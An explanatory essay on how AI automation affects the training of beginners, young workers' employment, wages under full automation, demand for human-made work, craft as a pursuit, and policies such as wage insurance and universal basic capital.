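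Workplaces do not necessarily provide the practice. Surgical trainees used to get it by doing work that the operation required anyway. When hospitals adopted surgical robots, which the senior surgeon could control from a console, they had less need for trainees to take part. Yao cites research by Beane, who found that the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working and that some trainees invented their own methods. Once a machine does the work that trainees learned from, practice becomes a separate expense. Bainbridge thought this expense might be greatest for the most reliable systems, because their operators rarely get to practise on real faults.

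## Who trains beginners when machines do beginners' work

Beginners in many crafts practice by doing dull work for low pay. The pay is low partly because they are also being trained, so the arrangement can fail when a machine does the dull work for less.

### Paying for training with work

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that a competitive firm will not pay to teach skills useful elsewhere, because workers could take them to a rival. Trainees must therefore bear the cost, usually by accepting less pay than their work is worth rather than by handing over money, as Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. A law firm might bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews. That income covers her salary and training before she can leave with what she has learned.

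Other beginners work long hours in exchange for training. Ide mentions unpaid trainees in restaurant kitchens, and junior investment bankers who routinely work 100 to 110 hours a week and under-report their hours to get around an 80-hour limit.

Suppose that an expert gives up $30,000 a year of her own income to teach a beginner, whose routine work is worth $50,000 a year to her. Then a machine becomes able to do the same work for $5,000:

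| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the beginner's work | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of teaching | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| What is left to pay the beginner | $20,000 | −$25,000 |

The work is just as useful as before, but the expert has no reason to pay more for it than the machine costs. Even an unpaid beginner now costs her $25,000 a year. The beginner would have to pay her that much and find money to live on.

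The training could still be a good investment. If three years of it cost $75,000 and raised the beginner's later earnings by $15,000 a year, it would pay for itself in five years. But few beginners have $75,000, and they would struggle to borrow it. A bank can take a house if the borrower stops paying the mortgage, but it can't take a lawyer's judgement. It also can't easily check how much judgement the lawyer has acquired, because much of it is tacit. Students do borrow for university, but often from governments or with government backing, and a degree is easier to verify than good judgement.

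The expert could also teach for free and recover her costs by underpaying the beginner after the training ends. But by then the beginner can work for somebody else, which is the same problem Becker described.

### Ide's model of novices and experts

In a paper revised in June 2026, Ide models what happens when a whole economy depends on this bargain. The model has four main assumptions:

1. Everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Novices all start out the same, with no money. Experts differ in skill.
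2. An expert's project consists of a fixed set of routine tasks. Machines do some of them, and do them better than novices would. Novices do the rest, and each project needs more than one novice.
3. A novice who works for an expert has that expert's level of skill in the next period.
4. Novices accept lower wages to work for better experts, because they will earn more later. Wages cannot fall below zero.

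There are as many novices as experts, but each project needs more than one novice, so some experts have to go without. These are the least skilled ones, who produce nothing and teach nobody. The next generation learns only from the better experts, so average skill rises and the economy grows. If each project needs *n* novices, the best 1/*n* of experts teach, and in the long run output is multiplied in each period by

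*n*^*θ*

where *θ* is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when exceptionally skilled experts are more common.

Now suppose that machines learn to do more of the routine tasks, so *n* falls. Output rises at once for two reasons. The machines do the new tasks better than novices did, and the novices whom the best experts no longer need go to weaker experts, who can now run projects too. But those novices also learn from the weaker experts, and a generation later they are weaker teachers themselves. The values that Ide uses to illustrate the model give these results:

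| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Novices per project | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Experts who teach | The best 59% | The best 83% |
| Growth in output per period | 30% | 10% |

In Ide's illustrative figures, which are not estimates, output is 68% higher when the automation arrives than it would otherwise have been. The lead falls to 41% after one period and 19% after two, and is gone after three. After four, output is 16% lower than it would have been without the automation. Ide's discount rate suggests that a period is about ten years, so the reversal takes roughly three decades.

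Every novice has a job throughout and still gets hands-on practice. The harm comes entirely from who teaches whom, so a count of entry-level jobs would not show it.

The best experts replace their novices with machines because wages cannot fall below zero. A novice might earn far more later by learning from the best expert in the field, but she cannot offer to work for less than nothing in return. The expert therefore compares the machine only with the novice's current work, and ignores what the novice would later earn and teach. Ide proves that automation can reduce the total income of present and future generations, provided that people give the future enough weight.

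The consulting firm McKinsey accepts only 0.6% of applicants. Ide sees this as a sign of the excess demand, though he acknowledges that firms also reject applicants to select the most able.

The basic model probably exaggerates how much a mentor matters, because in it novices copy their mentor's skill exactly and growth comes only from spreading existing skills. People who also learn from colleagues, books or AI would lose less by having a weaker mentor. Still, Ide cites evidence that the first job has lasting effects. Oyer found that economists who graduated when universities were hiring few people started in lower-ranked jobs and produced less research for years afterwards. Arellano-Bover found that young people in Spain who started at larger firms earned more long afterwards, apparently in part because they learned more there. Neither study involves AI, and reports that AI is pushing graduates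 towards smaller, less prestigious firms are so far anecdotal.

### When automation brings beginners more good teachers

In the basic model, each expert can run only one project, however much the machines do. Ide relaxes this assumption and finds that automation can then speed up learning.

Suppose a law partner needs four juniors for each deal and has time for one deal at a time. With AI, she needs only three juniors per deal, and she spends so much less time supervising that she can take on two deals at once. She now trains six juniors instead of four.

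This requires AI to be much better than the juniors at the tasks it takes over. If it is only slightly better, it replaces them without saving the partner much time. This also fails if the juniors' remaining work takes up her day, because faster machines don't shorten that work.

New tasks for beginners would help too. The electronic spreadsheet took over clerks' arithmetic, but it also gave junior analysts data to standardise and complicated formulas to check. Automation doesn't harm learning if the task it removes never brought the beginner into useful contact with the expert. A junior lawyer loses little when a machine takes over photocopying contracts, because juniors learn much more from drafting them for a partner to correct.

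Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like the harmful case. He cites a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger, in which firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment did not change. But the results don't show whether the juniors lost places with the best experts or with mediocre ones, the distinction that matters in his model.

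### One expert and one novice

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) asks whether an expert would still find it worthwhile to train a novice. In their model, the expert has a reason to teach slowly, because a novice who has learned everything can leave.

A simplified calculation shows how slowly. Let a fully trained worker produce *Y* a year, and let *r* be the interest rate. The expert keeps everything the trainee produces during *T* years of training. The trainee stays only if finishing is worth at least as much as leaving now, so with *s* years still to go, the expert can let her know at most enough to produce

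*Y* × e⁻ʳˢ

a year, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The trainee produces more as the years pass, but later income is worth less to the expert today, and the two effects cancel exactly. The expert's total gain, valued at the start, is therefore

*T* × *Y* × e⁻ʳᵀ

which is largest when *T* = 1/*r*. At an interest rate of 10%, training lasts ten years. The trainee learns enough on the first day to produce *Y*/e, or about 37% of a trained worker's output, and the expert rations the rest.

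AI that does basic work almost for free makes a trainee worthless until she is better than it. If AI can do less than 37% of what a trained worker can, this changes nothing, since the expert would have taught the trainee that much immediately anyway. If it can do more, the training has to start at a higher level, which leaves the expert less knowledge to sell. Garicano and Rayo therefore compare the output of a fully trained worker with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. When this ratio is above e, training is at least as profitable as before AI. With *Y* unchanged, the simplified calculation gives:

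| Ratio | Length of training at 10% interest | Expert's gain compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 10 years | 100% |
| 2 | 6.9 years | 94% |
| 1.25 | 2.2 years | 49% |

Harm begins below the threshold e, but falling slightly below it does little damage and does not end apprenticeships. However, the calculation leaves out the cost of recruiting and teaching, so a real firm would stop training long before the gain reached zero.

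AI can also make trained workers more productive, which raises *Y* and gives the trainee more to learn. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes the outcome as a race between two effects. At a law firm, AI takes away juniors' menial work but also lets the most experienced associates do and bill more. If the second effect is large enough, partners will want more juniors.

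Garicano and Rayo worry that experts will stop training people. In Ide's basic model, everyone still gets training, but more people get it from weaker experts. A subsidy for every junior position might solve the problem Garicano and Rayo worry about, but it would do little about Ide's unless it favoured positions with the best teachers.

### Keeping workers in practice as a fallback

A firm might train people for its own protection, because someone has to take over when the machine fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI writes about three quarters of new code at Google and engineers approve it. When the code is wrong or the AI is unavailable, an engineer has to do the work alone.

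Their model has two periods and a worker who is worse at the task than AI is when the AI works. Giving her some of the work lowers output now but maintains or improves her skill for the next period. If no rival can hire workers away, beginners would benefit, because the firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers. They have the most to learn, and the firm can bring them up to a useful standard most cheaply.

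Competition for workers can lead firms to give practice to people who are already almost as good as the AI, leaving little for beginners. Singh and colleagues assume that firms have similar pay scales and cannot outbid one another, so they compete by offering jobs in which people learn. These jobs attract skilled workers most, because extra skill adds more to what they can earn elsewhere than it would for beginners.

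If workers pay little attention to what they would learn in a job, competition reduces practice overall, as Becker would have predicted. Two identical firms can also end up behaving differently, with one training workers and the other hiring workers the first has trained.

The amount of practice also depends on how often the AI fails. In the model, practice can be greatest when the AI usually works but sometimes fails, because a firm doesn't need a fallback for a machine that never fails. A firm with a very reliable AI may therefore have little incentive to train people, even though Bainbridge expected these systems to have the highest training costs.

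Some firms protect beginners' practice. Singh and colleagues report that the oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. Firms could also build the first job around correcting AI. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches such a career for call centres. Beginners start by handling calls, then take difficult calls passed up to them, evaluate the quality of AI's work, design its conversations and finally supervise operations. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay for this or hire fewer juniors and hope to find experienced people elsewhere.

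### What has happened to young workers' jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks young workers' employment using payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million Americans a month. It divides occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks AI could do or help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. This is the study's headline gap, up from 15% in July 2025.

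Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than letting more of them go. This pattern is consistent with beginners' work losing value while experts' work did not, but it could have other causes. Google economists blamed higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some good replies. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains without technology firms. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with the tasks. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the results, adds that young workers in exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. The later fall therefore isn't just the end of a pandemic hiring boom.

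They also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll records do. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

France shows a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the headline figure as 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people are also leaving their jobs, which leaves fewer vacancies for beginners whether or not a firm uses AI. Firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. The French Treasury's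 *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because AI is too recent and firms' use of it is still modest.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, looked at unemployment instead. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* that McCrory wrote in July that unemployment had not risen more among Americans whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. He too noted that firms were hiring fewer young people in exposed jobs. The two findings are compatible because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a waiter counts as employed. McCrory's comparison is good evidence against mass displacement but a poor test of whether beginners can still enter a craft.

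Together, the American and French studies make it likely that young people are finding it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI, but it remains uncertain how much of this difficulty AI causes. None of the studies measures training. Juniors who still have jobs may now learn much less from them, and according to Ide, even those who get plenty of practice may be learning from the wrong person.

### Residencies, schools and simulators

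Autor and Thompson accept that AI may remove beginners' first jobs, and point out that firms cannot all rely on hiring people who gained their experience somewhere else. But they expect other institutions to provide that experience, such as formal education, trade apprenticeships, medical residencies, legal clerkships and flight simulators. They note that some of these are unpaid and others charge the trainee, and argue that such training can thrive if expert workers are valuable enough.

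Several of these examples depend on the same bargain that AI threatens. A medical resident treats patients, a law clerk does research for a judge and an electrician's apprentice pulls cables. If a machine did that work, the hospital, court or electrician would need another reason to take on a beginner. Residencies also rely on public money. The US federal government pays hospitals billions of dollars a year towards them, mostly through Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people.

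Schools and simulators do not need the trainee's work to be useful, so AI cannot undermine them in the same way. But somebody has to pay the whole cost of the training, because the trainee's work does not offset any of it. A full-motion flight simulator costs millions of dollars, though many pilots can share it. Airlines have to pay because regulators will not let untrained crews fly, but no regulator requires software firms to train programmers.

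Autor and Thompson do not estimate what such training would cost if it had to replace beginners' jobs in many occupations. In the example of the expert and the beginner, the shortfall is $25,000 a year, or $125,000 over the five years that ten thousand hours of practice take. Covering it for 75,000 new beginners a year, the number of permanent hires that France has reportedly lost, would cost more than $9 billion a year once five yearly groups were training at the same time. This is only a rough estimate, because many of those jobs would never have led to a craft.

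Governments could share the cost. Garicano points to Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wages when firms provide certified training. But a wage subsidy alone would not restore the bargain in the example. If the expert paid the beginner $20,000, she would lose $45,000 a year. A 90% refund would return $18,000, so she would still lose $27,000. The subsidy mostly gives the beginner something to live on, so a government would also have to pay for the expert's time.

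Garicano also suggests that competing firms could pay for training jointly. That reduces the temptation to let a rival do the training, but only among the firms that join. A compulsory levy on the whole industry would make the other firms pay too. As Kellogg Insight mentions, firms could also make trainees promise to work for lower pay afterwards. That puts the cost back on the trainee and ties her to one employer.

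Rayo would prefer universities to teach general principles, so that graduates start work able to do things that AI cannot. This would shorten the unprofitable part of their training, but tacit knowledge is hard to teach in lectures. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, a reply in *Issues in Science and Technology* to an article by Autor, argues that professionals develop judgement early in their careers by struggling with methods, data and cases. If so, universities would have to provide much more supervised practice than most do now, which would cost more than lectures.

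The cheapest solution would be for AI to do some of the teaching. If it reduced the expert's teaching cost from $30,000 to $5,000, an unpaid beginner whose work was worth $5,000 would no longer cost her anything. Someone would still have to pay the beginner's living expenses, but student grants and loans already address that problem. This solution works only if AI can teach judgement, and experiments on learning with AI have given mixed results.

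Even if the money is available, it may come too late. Autor and Thompson expect the new institutions to appear when experts are valuable enough, but experts become more valuable only once they are scarce. A firm that stopped hiring 23-year-olds in 2026 might not notice that it lacked experienced 35-year-olds until 2038, and could not train them quickly. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) warns that today's productivity gains may not outlast the generation that trained before AI.

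Nobody knows whether the economy will still need those 35-year-olds. If AI can do expert work by 2038, much of the money spent on training them will have been wasted, at least as an economic investment. If it can't, a country that didn't train them will be short of people who can direct the machines and catch their mistakes. A 22-year-old who pays for her own training risks several years and most of her savings on a single occupation. A government can spread the risk across many occupations and millions of taxpayers, which is a reason for it to cover more of the cost than it did when beginners could work in exchange for training.

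## What people would be paid for if machines did all thinking better

If AI can do expert work by 2038, the people who trained for that work will need to earn money some other way. Suppose the pessimist is right and machines become better than people at every kind of thinking, including whatever new jobs require. There is still an economic reason to expect that people would have work, but it might not pay enough to live on.

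### Comparative advantage and the limit on wages

Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than anyone else would, even if others do it better. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either 1,000 units of research or 10 units of care, while an hour of human work produces 1 unit of either. Machines are better at both, but a machine gives up 100 units of research for every unit of care, while a person gives up only 1. If ten people each spend an hour on care instead of research, they free an hour of computing for research. The economy loses 10 units of research and gains 1,000, with the same amount of care, so people should do the caring.

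The same figures limit what people can earn. If an hour of computing costs $100, a machine provides care at $10 a unit, so nobody will pay a person more than $10 for an hour of it. If computing falls to $5 an hour, the limit falls to 50 cents. In general, the wage cannot exceed

*p* × *a*

where *p* is the price of an hour of computing and *a* is the computing time needed to replace an hour of human work, here a tenth of an hour.

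Comparative advantage leaves people with work to do, but it doesn't ensure that the work pays a living wage or involves craft. People end up with the work where machines outperform them by the smallest margin, and that work may take little skill.

A wage of 50 cents an hour buys more than it might seem to, because cheap computing also makes care and research cheaper. Whatever computing costs, a worker who earns the maximum can buy 1 unit of care or 100 units of research with an hour's pay. But she would struggle to afford things that computing does not make cheaper, such as a home on scarce land. If her rent stays at $1,000 a month, she can pay it with 100 hours of work at $10 an hour. At 50 cents she would need 2,000 hours, and a month has fewer than 750.

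Amodei doubts that people would get even this much. He argues that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs could make trading with people pointless. Suppose finding, instructing and insuring a carer costs 60 cents an hour. If an hour of her work saves $10 of computing, an employer can pay her up to $9.40, but if it saves only 50 cents, the employer would lose money even if she worked for free.

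Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses a common analogy in which people are to AI as ants are to people. Human time is valuable, so people could in principle gain by giving ants some of their work, but they don't, largely because nobody can bargain with an ant. People are much easier to instruct than ants, and AI could hire and supervise them cheaply, so transaction costs might fall along with wages. Amodei's objection is a serious possibility, but it depends on whether wages or transaction costs fall faster.

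### Wages when computing can do all essential work

Restrepo finds a similar limit for a whole economy. He assumes that a finite amount of computing can replace any human work, including physical work, which it would do through machines, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. Some work is a "bottleneck", meaning the economy cannot keep growing unless this work expands or becomes extremely valuable. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. The economy can grow without more of the work he calls "supplementary", such as arts and crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics.

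Comparative advantage would not keep any bottleneck work entirely human, because human hours are limited. If care were a bottleneck and only people did it, research would keep growing while the supply of care stayed fixed. Machines would eventually have to provide care too, and from then on the cost of computing would set carers' wages. Only supplementary work can stay entirely human, and it pays less than the cost of the computing needed to replace it, since otherwise machines would take it over.

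If all work is a bottleneck, total output eventually becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the amount of computing, *H* is the computing it would take to replace all human work, and *A* is the output from each unit of computing. Labour's share of income is then *H*/(*Q* + *H*), which shrinks towards zero as *Q* grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations a second, which makes nearly 10²⁸ for eight billion people. If the world's computers reached 10³⁰, about a billion times the present capacity he cites, labour would receive less than 1% of income. In today's industrialised economies it receives roughly 60%.

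A small share of an enormous income can still be a good wage. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy with no computing. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce things the old way. If they could produce more there than they earned outside, setting up such zones would be profitable, and employers outside would have to pay more to keep their workers.

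The proof has several weak points. Restrepo acknowledges that the zone would have to compete with AI companies for land and energy, though he expects AI to increase the supply of both. The zone would also need people who still know the old ways of working, and never-skilling would make them scarce. And the result applies to workers as a group, so some individuals could still lose a great deal.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, add that today's economy is partly automated, and that it is unclear whether full automation would make workers better off than they are now. They also doubt that workers would receive the full value of their work if the owners of AI had overwhelming political power.

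Wages could reach this end point gradually or suddenly. If computing is scarce, machines take over each task only when computing becomes cheap enough, and wages adjust gradually. If automation depends instead on better algorithms, each breakthrough can automate a task at once. Workers whose skill is the last bottleneck may earn more than ever until a breakthrough suddenly cuts their pay to the cost of the computing that can replace them. In that case, high pay for a skill would not mean that it is safe to learn.

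Thompson and colleagues expect the transition to be slow, because microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by 8% a year in 2008–2013. But they also cite an estimate that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, so AI could still improve quickly even if chips improve more slowly.

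### Work that people want a person to do

The limit on wages applies only where customers would accept a machine's version of the work. Susskind calls the exceptions "preference limits". In these cases, a machine might do the task better and still not provide what the customer wants. A customer may find a chair more beautiful because a person made it. Spectators watch a sprinter to see how fast a human can run. Someone who is dying may want the company of a person who can feel their distress as well as understand it.

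Chess is the best evidence that such preferences can survive. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov wondered whether professional tournaments would continue and find sponsors. Centaur chess died out, but ordinary chess is more popular than ever, even though every player is now weaker than a program on a phone. The skill kept its value because spectators judge players against other people.

But few people make a living from chess. Spectators want to watch the best players, and one broadcast can serve them all. Handmade furniture and bedside care can employ many more people, because each customer takes hours of someone's time.

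The number of livelihoods depends on how much people spend on human work. If they spend a share *s* of total income *Y* on it, and *N* people do the work, the average wage is

*sY* / *N*

Suppose the economy produces $200,000 a year for each person who wants a job. If people spend 5% of that on human work, the average wage is $10,000, and if they spend 20%, it is $40,000. These wages rise with the economy as long as that share stays the same, unlike wages that depend on the price of computing.

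Restrepo excludes this outcome from his model by assuming that enough computing can make up for any missing human touch. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman AI doctor because the doctor wasn't human. They probably wouldn't, because they want the child to recover. The argument is much weaker for sport, because spectators pay partly to see human struggle, as Thompson and colleagues point out.

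Amodei is also sceptical. He writes that many people report finding AI easier to talk to about personal problems than a therapist, and that his sister found Claude had a better bedside manner than her doctors during a difficult pregnancy. His sister's experience is one anecdote, told by the head of the company that makes Claude. Still, people may care less about human contact than they expect to, and the jobs that depend on it would have to employ nearly everyone.

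Taste can also change. A writer for the Long Now Foundation recalls that people used to admire machine-made things for their perfection and want them "factory fresh", whereas now they prize things that no machine has touched. That preference could reverse again. It also protects makers only if buyers can tell which goods people made, since a seller who secretly uses a machine can charge less.

Finally, customers need money to pay for human work. If a few owners of computing receive most of the income, the amount of human work depends on what they want to buy, and each of them can use only so many handmade chairs. The same income spread across millions of households would probably support more carpenters.

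### When office workers move into manual jobs

Office workers might instead turn to physical jobs that machines cannot yet do. Amodei thinks this would gain them only a little time, because machines already do a lot of physical work and AI will help engineers build better robots.

Even without robots, office workers who moved into manual jobs would compete with the people already doing them. Suppose 60 of every 100 workers have office jobs and 40 have manual ones. If 20 office workers move, the number of manual workers rises by half. If pay falls by about half a percent for every 1% increase in workers, manual wages drop by about 18%. People in a richer economy might want enough new homes and repairs to offset this, but demand would have to grow as quickly as the workers arrive.

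Pay would probably fall first in work that people can learn quickly, such as deliveries and cleaning, as it did for inventory clerks. Electricians need years of training, which keeps most newcomers out for a while. But that delay would be shorter if AI helped beginners learn the trade or guided them through each step of a job.

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses this movement to work out when a government should tax AI. In its model, AI lowers the pay of cognitive workers relative to manual workers. As long as cognitive workers are still better off, AI narrows the gap, and the government should subsidise it. Once AI has lowered cognitive pay so far that these workers start to consider manual jobs, more AI widens the gap, and the government should tax AI and subsidise manual work. A universal basic income (an equal payment to everyone)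 does not change this result.

The model's warning sign is more useful than its tax rates. The model fixes in advance who is better at which kind of work, so it doesn't show how much manual pay would fall if many people moved into manual work. A real tax would also require officials to distinguish AI from ordinary software and machinery, which the model does by definition.

### Craft as a pursuit

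People might keep practising crafts without being able to live on them. *Skill Nostalgia* (Fitzgerald, 2026) introduces an essay on this subject that the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote published in the magazine Aeon in July 2026. Habgood-Coote uses "skill nostalgia" to mean a longing for old forms of skilled work. The essay's examples include television contests in baking and blacksmithing, a whaling song with hundreds of millions of views, and luxury versions of the French worker's jacket.

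Another example is Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. Buyers spent about $11 billion there in 2024, or roughly $2,000 for each of its more than 5 million sellers, before the cost of materials. For most sellers, this can only be a sideline.

Fitzgerald reads the essay as a defence of nostalgia, which can help people recover ideals that might improve the future. Habgood-Coote compares the present mood with the nineteenth-century Arts and Crafts movement, which opposed industrial production. The comparison also shows the economic difficulty, because William Morris, the movement's best-known designer, wanted beautiful handmade things for everyone, but most people could not afford what his firm made.

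*Baking, pottery, hand sewing* (2026), an essay in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, is much less sympathetic to such longing. It warns that people are idealising a past that never existed, and that this can turn into a reactionary hostility to machines. The poverty of the handloom weavers supports part of this criticism and is a good reason not to recreate their working conditions, but it doesn't mean people should stop weaving by hand.

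AI may not be the main cause of the longing for old crafts. On the KQED radio programme *‘Skill Nostalgia’ and the Appeal of Craftsmanship* (2026), Habgood-Coote traced this preoccupation back thousands of years.

People who practise a craft for its own sake need time, even if they don't need customers. Ten thousand hours of practice would take about five years full-time, but about twenty at ten hours a week. People with a good income from another source could practise full-time, and might reach a higher standard than a carpenter who has to hurry to make a profit. They could also undercut that carpenter, because someone who builds tables for pleasure can sell them for the price of the wood.

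Amateur craft may also fail to make people feel useful. Restrepo writes that work has given people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped. A family can still use a good table, but the economy would grow just as fast without it.

### What Autor and Thompson fear

The economists Autor and Thompson consider a future in which human labour is no longer scarce enough to be worth paying for. Beachfront homes and social status would still be scarce, but most people would have nothing to sell in exchange for them. They expect three problems. People would lose a source of purpose and community, although many existing jobs provide little of either. Most income would go to whoever owned the machines, and democracy might not survive.

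Autor and Thompson fear for democracy because of how governments treat people without jobs. In the United States, they argue, politicians see workers as contributors with a right to make demands, but put punitive restrictions on public support for adults who could work but don't. If nearly everyone depended on that support, voters might lose their influence. Amodei similarly worries that democracy depends on the economy needing ordinary people. A strike, for example, has no force if nobody needs the strikers' work. Autor and Thompson add that the crisis could come well before machines do everything, if labour's share of income fell steeply within a decade or two.

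Autor and Thompson propose "universal basic capital", which would give every person a stake in productive assets from birth. Shareholders receive dividends as owners, whereas a basic income depends on politicians renewing it year after year. The shares also act as insurance, because if machines replace workers, the profits from machines should rise as wages fall. They want the stakes to be large, carry voting rights, and be protected against early sale to the rich.

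The ownership stakes would have to be large to replace wages, as a rough calculation shows. If a government gave a newborn $20,000 in shares that earned 5% a year after inflation, and she reinvested all the dividends, she would have about $141,000 at 40. She could then draw about $7,000 a year without reducing her capital. That would be a useful supplement to a wage but a poor replacement for one, unless AI raised returns far above 5%.

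Ownership is vulnerable to politics too, since a government that can cut a basic income can also tax dividends or weaken shareholders' votes. But voters may defend something they own more fiercely than a payment they receive. Restrepo suggests a variant in which society treats computing as a public resource, like land, and shares out the returns.

Amodei favours progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies, and suggests that rich firms might keep paying employees who no longer add economic value. Continued pay would help those firms' existing employees, but not a school-leaver looking for a first job. National schemes would also leave people out. Autor and Thompson admit that their proposals would do nothing for most of the world's workers, who live in countries that own little of the technology.

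### Building AI that makes skill more valuable

The alternative is to keep labour from losing its value. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) calls a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skill more valuable by expanding what workers can do. It uses the example of aircraft mechanics, who number about 161,000 in the United States and have median pay of $79,000.

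One imaginary tool would guide an untrained person through every aircraft repair, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do it. Another would analyze a trained mechanic's photographs and measurements, suggest tests, fill in the paperwork and create practice cases. Both could make repairs cheaper. The first would also let displaced office workers compete for mechanics' jobs, while the second would still require people who understood aircraft.

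Acemoglu and colleagues think only technologies that create new tasks for people are unambiguously pro-worker. Computer networks and automatic lighting, for example, gave electricians new systems to install and maintain. Tools that let less skilled people do expert work have mixed effects, because they raise some workers' pay and lower others'. The three economists say companies invest too little in pro-worker AI because companies expect to earn more by automating expertise and because AI researchers treat machines that surpass people as the highest goal.

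Gans, another economist, finds a paradox in the definition. A tool that gives more people a skill makes that skill less scarce, and usually less valuable. Education does the same. Literacy paid well when few people could read, and universal schooling removed that advantage, but nobody calls schools anti-worker. Gans adds that a tool's effects are hard to predict. An AI teaching assistant might make trained teachers more effective, or it might let people with less training replace them.

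Acemoglu and colleagues do not say that other technologies are undesirable, so the dispute is partly about a label. But Gans's objection matters for policy, because a government that subsidised only tools that kept expertise scarce could protect well-paid experts from competition. For craft, the most useful part of the proposal is its emphasis on new tasks, because people replaced lost crafts with new tasks in the past.

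The proposal for pro-worker AI depends on machines remaining imperfect. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI is better suited to collaboration than automation because people can't trust it to act alone. If it became reliable and better at all thinking, a company would have little reason to keep the mechanic's judgement, and AI could take on the new tasks too. Pro-worker AI can therefore make the optimistic outcome more likely, but it offers little protection if the pessimist is right.

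### Policies that make sense either way

A government does not know whether people will find new crafts above AI, so it should prefer policies that are useful in both cases:

| | If people find new crafts | If machines do all thinking better |
|---|---|---|
| Wider ownership of capital | Supports people whose own skills lose value | Provides income when wages cannot |
| Wage insurance | Helps people move to a new job | Helps only while other jobs pay enough |
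| Equal tax treatment of training and machinery | Encourages firms to train people | Has little effect |
| Pro-worker AI | Makes skills more valuable | Works only until AI can do the new tasks |

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and accept a worse-paid one. The American programme that Autor and Thompson describe covered half the difference, so someone who went from $60,000 a year to $40,000 could receive $10,000 a year, subject to limits on the amount and duration. Workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade and qualified for the insurance found work about three months sooner than similar workers who did not qualify. They also earned about $18,000 more over four years, not counting the insurance payments. The programme paid for itself because workers paid more in taxes and received less in unemployment benefits, but it did not help them move back up to better jobs any faster.

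The tax change is simpler. The blog Conversable Economist notes that the American corporate tax code favours investment in machinery over investment in workers' skills. A government could remove that bias without predicting anything about AI. Better data would also be useful in both cases. Amodei wants governments to collect frequent, detailed figures on how firms use AI, which would help show whether displaced workers are finding skilled jobs or crowding into manual ones.

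Universal basic capital is the strongest hedge of these, because it is useful even if AI raises the value of some people's skills and destroys the value of others'. It is also the slowest. Autor and Thompson expect ownership would take several decades to spread even if governments began with today's newborns. A country could introduce wage insurance after wages started to fall, but by then it would be too late to build capital for the people who were losing their jobs.
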